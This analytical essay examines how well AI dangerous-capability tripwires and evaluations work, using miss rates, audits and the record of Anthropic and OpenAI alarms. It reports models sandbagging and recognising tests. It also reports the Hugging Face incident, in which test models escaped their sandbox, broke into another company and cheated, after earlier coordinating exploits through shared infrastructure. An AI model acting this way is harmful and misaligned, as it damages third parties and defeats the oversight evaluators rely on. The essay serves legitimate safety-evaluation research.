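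A developer can improve its chances of finding a missed model by concentrating its audits on models that scored just below the threshold. Suppose it audits three of the six models ranked 8 to 13 and one of the seven ranked 14 to 20. The missed model ranked 12th, so the chance of finding it rises from 31% to 50%. Each dangerous model found in the upper group counts as two, because the developer audited half of that group. If the audit finds the missed model, the estimated miss rate is therefore 2/6, or 0.33.

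This plan works badly if the missed model scored very low, for example because it underperformed on purpose. The developer would then have only a one in seven chance of finding the model, and finding it would raise the estimate to 7/11, or 0.64. Some audits should therefore go to models with low scores, even though most of those audits will find nothing. Finding one dangerous model in use without safeguards would justify an audit even if the resulting estimate was poor.

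### Estimating misses from confirmed events alone

Audits are expensive, so a developer might want to estimate its misses from the events it already knows about. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled cases, where some cases are known positives and the rest are an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives.

The simplest version assumes that every event has the same chance, *c*, of being known. If the developer has confirmed four events and *c* is 0.8, it can infer that there are about five in all. But someone has to supply *c*. An equal chance for every event also means that *d*₁ equals *d*₀, in which case the observed miss rate needed no correction. The assumption of equal chances is false when an alarm prompts the reference study.

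Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, worked on the reverse problem of finding false alarms. They studied monitors that watch AI agents for unsafe behaviour and found that 39% to 58% of the alarms were for safe behaviour. Their labelled examples were safe runs that had raised no alarm. These are a poor guide to safe runs that did raise one, because the monitor had separated the two groups.

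They compensated by adjusting the labelled examples to look more like runs that raise alarms. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, the method found a third more false alarms than the best existing technique of this kind. However, it only ranks alarms for human review and does not estimate how many are false. A developer could use confirmed events in a similar way to decide which unflagged models to audit first. Without a comparable adjustment, the developer would first audit models that resemble those its tripwire already catches.

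### Too few attempts

A capable model may fail a test through bad luck. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single run would miss the ability 70% of the time, while ten runs would all fail only 3% of the time.

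Three successes in ten are also compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, a set of ten runs would produce no successes about half the time. Missing a low success rate matters for misuse because an attacker may be able to keep trying. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would fail all ten test runs 90% of the time, yet someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

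That calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failure has no consequences. AISI's simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, but a failed attack on a real company might alert its staff. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Counting steps gives more information than counting completed attacks, because it also measures progress in failed runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. An alert threshold at 15 steps would have flagged Opus 4.6 before any model could complete the attack.

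A long test can also miss an ability that is needed only in its later steps. When the same version of Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", the industrial simulation, AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment.

### Small budgets, weak elicitation and later tools

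Some tests stop a model before it has finished. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually limit how many a model can use on each task. For one set of cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. A tripwire that required reliable success on all six tasks would have missed this capability if the model had been tested only under the limit.

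In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such limits. They gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit more than one answer.

| Test | Gain from larger token budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
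| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

A developer that raised only the token budget on HealthBench would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the models had reached their limit, although repeated answers showed that they could do better.

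These gains probably overstate what an ordinary user would get, because the score counts the best answer of many, and in half the runs the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. Which figure is more relevant depends on the misuse, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked, while someone growing a virus may not know for days.

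McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. If a developer never raises the token limit in its test, the test's miss rate is therefore likely to rise while the base rate is also rising.

Better supporting software can make an even larger difference. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws known as buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model a new set-up, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. A tripwire set at 50% would have triggered only in the second test. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, but a developer still can't rule out that someone will find a better set-up for its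 newest model.

Some of these improvements come only after release. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities written with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities once a system is in use. It concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

Whether such a discovery counts as a miss depends on the definition of an event. If an event is a model that is dangerous with the tools available when it is tested, a model that becomes dangerous through a tool invented a year later was not a miss. A developer trying to protect the public should use a broader definition that covers tools and fine-tuning (further training) users could plausibly add while the model is in use, a period with no clear end if anyone can download the model's files.

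### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether each conversation was an evaluation. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

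Li and colleagues treat this ability to recognise tests when asked as an upper limit on how often models notice them unprompted. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. A high score on EvalDetectBench is therefore a reason to check a model's test results more carefully, but it does not show that those results are too low.

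Evaluators may also be unable to reach a verdict when a model recognises that it is being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If a reference study of a dangerous capability ended this way, the developer should record the model as unresolved. Counting it as harmless without evidence would lower the observed miss rate.

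### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), methods of detecting it remain underdeveloped. One idea comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. A patient who does worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test must know some of the right answers to avoid them. Small language models that had been told to underperform did not score worse than guessing, so a score at or above chance does not rule out sandbagging.

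*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) judged that models at the time were unlikely to escape basic monitoring, but added that researchers increasingly see such monitoring as fragile. It also raised the possibility of someone deliberately training a model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests. None of this evidence quantifies how much sandbagging adds to the miss rate.

### When the reference study fails too

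The worst of these causes are those that also mislead the reference study. Suppose a tripwire misses 20% of events. Half of the misses are due to unlucky runs, and the reference study later finds 60% of those. It finds none of the other half, because their cause affects it too, as when a model underperforms whenever it recognises a test. The study therefore finds 30% of all misses, so *d*₀ is 0.3. With *d*₁ at 0.9, the observed miss rate is 8%.

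The developer then adds enough runs to eliminate the unlucky misses. The observed miss rate falls to zero, but the true rate is still 10%. A random audit would not reveal the problem, even if it covered every unflagged model, because it would use the same reference study. The Begg and Greenes correction would not help either, because it is valid only if the reference test's results are correct.

A reference study therefore needs different weaknesses from the tripwire. Another team could run it, with its own tools and a much larger token budget. It would also need methods that don't rely on the model's cooperation, in case the model is sandbagging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so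 that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outsiders usually can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internals.

Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task is another option. Barnett and Thiergart think it might work where people can supply training examples, such as known software flaws, but not for abilities that no human has.

Researchers can measure how well a reference study detects hidden capabilities by running it on models whose abilities they already know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which were underperforming and on which tests. A developer could estimate *d*₀ by repeating such exercises. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of underperformance the first team thought to build, and five models would give a very wide interval.

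Ordinary use after release is the check least likely to miss the same dangerous capabilities as a tripwire, because it isn't a test and millions of people may take part. But tripwires are meant to make it unnecessary to discover dangerous capabilities this way.

### What can evaluations establish?

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but not what it can't. A model's failure on a test proves little, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance.

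They make a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. That could be possible if only evaluators can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, provided nobody steals the model. They think current evaluations fall short of this. They see no solution for models that might cause harm by acting on their own, since such a model could use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

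In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was good enough. They also propose that development stop if outside experts find the defence inadequate.

An outside review of a real safety argument reached a milder version of the same conclusion. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument, which took about four person-months. The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked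 them in actual use. They also noted that DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the tests.

One reply is that a tripwire can be useful without providing proof. If 25% of models are dangerous and 20% of harmless models raise alarms, a test that misses half of all dangerous models still lowers the chance of danger from 25% to 17% when it raises no alarm. The lack of an alarm would carry no information only if the miss rate reached 80%, because dangerous and harmless models would then be equally likely to raise none. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support, which is evidence of this limited kind.

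The critics can answer that the calculation needs a miss rate, and nobody knows the miss rate for causes that also make the reference study miss the capability. If a model can recognise any test and chooses to fail it, the absence of an alarm is no reassurance. This objection is strong for models that might act on their own, but weaker for misuse by people with modest resources, because evaluators can test with larger budgets and better access than those people have, and a human attacker can't use an ability that no human can bring out.

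The objection also applies only when a tripwire raises no alarm. An alarm requires evidence of what a model *can* do, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations provide this. Their argument therefore gives developers a reason to demand more evidence before treating an unflagged model as safe, but no reason to ignore alarms.

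## What does the record of real tripwires show?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several alarms over dangerous capabilities. In some cases the developer found that a model had the capability. More often it said it could not rule the capability out, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic's policy requires this second kind of alarm. The company must raise its protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, and also if it has not yet determined that the model is far enough below the threshold. OpenAI has chosen the same approach. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first that OpenAI treats as "High" in cybersecurity, and adds that OpenAI has no definitive evidence that the model reaches that level. OpenAI had made the same statement about ChatGPT agent and biology in July 2025, and about gpt-5-thinking a few weeks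 later.

| Model and date | Capability and level | Basis for the alarm | Response | Later evidence on the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapons, ASL-3 | Not ruled out | Filters on biology conversations, tighter security | Laboratory trial, inconclusive |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology, High | Not ruled out | Refusals, expert review of suspicious requests | None specific to this model |
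| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | Biology, High | Not ruled out | Safeguards for the High level | Same trial, last two weeks only |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cybersecurity, High | Not ruled out, though all three tests reached their thresholds | Monitoring, vetted access to advanced uses | No direct check |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical | Capability found | Full cyber abilities for a small group only | Broke into AISI's simulated network in every completed run |

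OpenAI later found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to be Critical in cybersecurity too, and GPT-6.2 Astra to be High in AI self-improvement.

### Claude Opus 4

A model reaches the weapons threshold for ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Claude 4 system card reports a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic regards a ratio of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and a ratio of five or more as a significant additional risk.

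Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, and Anthropic raised the alarm because the result was too close to it. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been almost 2.9 times the control average.

The other tests gave conflicting results. The table shows results from five of these tests for Opus 4, the smaller Sonnet 4 and the earlier Sonnet 3.7.

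| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, serious from 5× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Safe below 0.50, alarm above 0.80 | below 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Safe below 0.50, alarm above 0.80 | below 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | reached | reached | reached |
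| Bioweapons knowledge | 27 of 33 questions | 18 | 17 | 17 |

A rule that raised an alarm when any one test reached its threshold would have flagged all three models, because even Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on the virology questions. A rule that required all five tests to reach their thresholds would have flagged none. Anthropic considers the virology questions saturated, meaning they no longer separate models. Without them, the first rule would have flagged only Opus 4, because it reached the threshold on one virology task. This matches Anthropic's decision, but the company decided by weighing all the evidence together, including reports from outside experts who had tested the models. To draw a Molchan curve, someone would have to turn that judgement into a single score.

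Anthropic had also partly made the decision before it had the results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, which the company judged to be well below the threshold, it resolved to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need. It wanted to have the protections ready and to practice running them. These are good reasons, but an alarm settled in advance for the next big model does not show how accurate the tests are. A forecaster who used only release order would have raised the same alarm. The tests did have some influence, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time without the extra protections.

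In response, Anthropic installed classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful biology content, offered rewards to people who found ways around them, and put more than 100 security controls on Opus 4's files, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. It reserved the right to remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI raised its first High alarm in biology because it reasoned that several gains, each of which looked minor, could together move a model over the threshold. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High.

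The test results were mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%. On a set of virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors. It answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that depended on searching the literature; the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

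None of these results shows a score reaching a threshold that OpenAI had announced, so ChatGPT agent may not have triggered an alarm in the strict sense. OpenAI activated safeguards based on its judgement about the trend. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone make a biological weapon and sending suspicious requests to experts for review.

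### Why the laboratory trial doesn't settle the biology alarms

If these models could not help a novice, the alarms were false. The best public evidence is the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

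The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, by their later calculation. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely beforehand that the models doubled a novice's odds or had no effect. At the usual 5% significance level, the chance of a non-significant result is 64% if the models doubled the odds and about 95% if they had no effect, so such a result should lower that person's belief in a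 doubling from 50% to 40%. The same calculation for a tripling against no effect would lower belief in the tripling from 50% to 22%. The trial is therefore moderate evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a modest one.

The secondary results, by contrast, lean in favor of the group with AI. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and completion rates were higher on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range isn't comparable with the 2.8 times that Anthropic called acceptable in its planning trial, because Anthropic's figure is a ratio of marks for a written plan, not of success rates in the lab.

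Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch freely between them, so the trial's results can't be attributed to any single model. Opus 4 was available throughout. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and ChatGPT agent isn't on the list of models. The developers' safety classifiers were off, which makes the trial a fairer test of capability than ordinary use would be.

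**Users.** The participants' backgrounds suited the thresholds well, since most were undergraduates and about half studied biology. But 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone determined to cause harm might learn to use the models better and would not have to stop after eight weeks. OpenAI's experts had considered the real threat to be "a resourceful novice" who is willing to persist.

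**Tasks.** The experiment left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the steps into one project. Anthropic's threshold covers the whole route to a weapon, and the company's own trial had found the models useful for planning. A model could be dangerous because of help that the experiment did not measure.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Similar studies are scarce. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers with a trial of how much its models help people in this domain. Most biology alarms have no reference study, and the one existing study is compatible with either verdict.

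### GPT-5.3-Codex

Cybersecurity tests are closer to the real activity, because a simulated attack takes place on actual computers. OpenAI reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding serious exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched each skill to a test and set a threshold for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three thresholds.

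OpenAI calls these "canary thresholds" and considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because its simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder. An alarm built this way should produce some false alarms but few misses, provided the tests bring out what the model can do. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits" High. His wording presented an alarm based on doubt as a finding, so anyone compiling a record from news reports would have misclassified it.

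The alarm may also have depended on a very small difference in scores. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not reached High because it wasn't consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of 102 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points. If CVE-Bench was the test that separated the two models, which of them raised the alarm could have been a matter of chance.

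OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below its High threshold. It had used the same words for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, adding that it expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly. When capabilities rise this fast, a threshold will nearly always fall between two similar models.

### GPT-6 Astra

The first alarm at the Critical level was raised under uncertainty and later confirmed. Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased model and had paused internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical level on 1 September.

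OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at that level, but in practice the delays came while the level was still in doubt, and once it was confirmed, OpenAI limited access. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities.

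This alarm has the best supporting evidence. Experts watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in hardened software, and AISI's simulated attacks are a check from outside the company. But AISI's results show that Astra can attack a simulated network, which is less than the Critical definition requires.

### Was the Hugging Face incident a miss?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked the models to attack another company. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

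Whether it was a miss depends on the threshold, even though it looks like the clearest possible proof of a dangerous capability. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the wording of each developer's cyber threshold, which makes a comparison possible.

The conduct fits OpenAI's High level well. That level covers automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities, or automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. The Critical level is harder to judge. A model can meet it by producing working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems, but a single break-in can't establish that. A model can also meet it by devising and carrying out a novel attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The models did plan and execute an attack on their own initiative. A technical investigation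 would need to assess whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was novel, and experts could reasonably disagree on both.

Under Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", the incident alone would probably not cross the threshold. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version described worrying abilities, including chains of previously unknown exploits and extensive network intrusions, but put off setting a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. This matters because a developer without a threshold can't record a miss, however capable its models are, and Anthropic has had incidents of its own. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

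Whether the incident counts as a hit or a miss also depends on which models were involved and what level OpenAI had assigned them. CSIS reports neither. If OpenAI already treated them as High, as it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier, its High tripwire had worked and the incident counts as a hit at that level. If the conduct also met the Critical definition, the incident could be a miss at Critical, because OpenAI classified no model as Critical until 1 September. If OpenAI had not yet classified the models, the tripwire had not yet failed. In that case, the testing itself caused the harm, before there was a score to compare with a threshold.

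I lean towards the last reading, that a release tripwire was never placed to prevent this kind of failure. There had already been a warning outside any formal test. In the timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate exploits and cheat on impossible tasks. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel. OpenAI had noticed the problem, but its response was too weak. A Molchan diagram records only whether an alarm sounded, so it would not show this kind of failure.

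A tripwire that tests one copy of a model also may not measure what hundreds of copies can do together. METR, which investigated the incident for OpenAI, reported that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Judging a tripwire fairly would require a definition of an event that states how many copies an attacker could run.

### When the scoring decides

Even with a fixed test and threshold, the scoring method can determine whether an alarm sounds. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme case. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring method, and METR considers none of these estimates robust. Only the two higher estimates would have set off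 a hypothetical tripwire at 40 hours. If horizons double every four months, the lowest and highest estimates are about 18 months of progress apart.

Biology tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic gave its models questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Averaged over attempts, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.37. Counting only the best of 30 attempts at each question, they scored 0.81 and 0.74. Any threshold between 0.45 and 0.74 would flag neither model by the average and both by the best attempt. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right.

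Refusals are another example. On one OpenAI test of hands-on biology knowledge, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions. This lowers its published score, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A hypothetical model that answered 60% correctly and refused 30% would score 60% in the published chart and 90% for the threshold decision. The experts' consensus score on this test is 80%, so an outsider who saw only the chart could wrongly conclude that the model was well below expert level.

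These choices can move a tripwire along its Molchan curve even if the models don't change. When the choices affect some models more than others, as refusals do, they also change the models' ranking and therefore the curve itself. A developer should commit to a scoring method when it sets the threshold.

### How much of the diagram can be filled in

Calculating an alarm rate requires a list of all cases, including those that raised no alarm. The system cards and announcements above give 18 cases if each model is counted once per capability. A case counts as an alarm if the developer decided to treat the model as having reached ASL-3, High or a more severe level. The count relies on developers' decisions because the underlying scores are seldom available in full.

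- **Biology and other weapons:** flagged were Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 were not. (OpenAI's February 2026 card indicates that it treated the GPT-5 series as High.)
- **Cybersecurity:** flagged were GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex were not.
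- **AI self-improvement:** GPT-6.2 Astra was flagged. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6.2 Sol were not.

| Capability | Units | Alarms, capability found | Alarms, not ruled out | Alarm rate τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and other weapons | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| AI self-improvement | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| All | 18 | 4 | 7 | 0.61 |

The overall rate of 61% is rough. The 18 units are a small part of what developers have tested, and several are closely related. If the four GPT-5 models count as one family, the biology rate falls from 75% to 60%. Anthropic also ruled out the next level up, ASL-4, for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for weapons and for autonomous research. Counting those four verdicts as separate units would lower the overall rate to 50%. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds would need a separate list, because reaching one means only that a model might soon be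 dangerous.

The miss rate is far less certain, because seven units raised no alarm and no public reference study has examined them. Suppose OpenAI was right about the four units it found to be over the threshold. If all seven precautionary alarms were false and all seven unflagged units were dangerous, the tripwires missed seven of 11 dangerous units, or 64%. If none of the unflagged units was dangerous, the tripwires missed none. So even if OpenAI's findings are correct, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 64%. If all the precautionary alarms were also right, the upper limit falls to seven of 18, or 39%.

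GPT-5.2-Codex in cybersecurity is the most likely miss on the list. It matched GPT-5.3-Codex, its successor, on one test and came within three points of it on another, so if GPT-5.3-Codex had the High capability, GPT-5.2-Codex may well have had it too. With that single miss, the miss rate would be 17% (one of six events) if the only other events were GPT-5.3-Codex and the four findings, or 8% (one of 12) if every alarm was right.

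Outsiders can't narrow these ranges by checking the developers' decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and often change their frameworks without explanation. More alarms would help little, because they would only add flagged units whose status is in doubt. The most useful new evidence would be a reference study of the seven unflagged units, starting with GPT-5.2-Codex.
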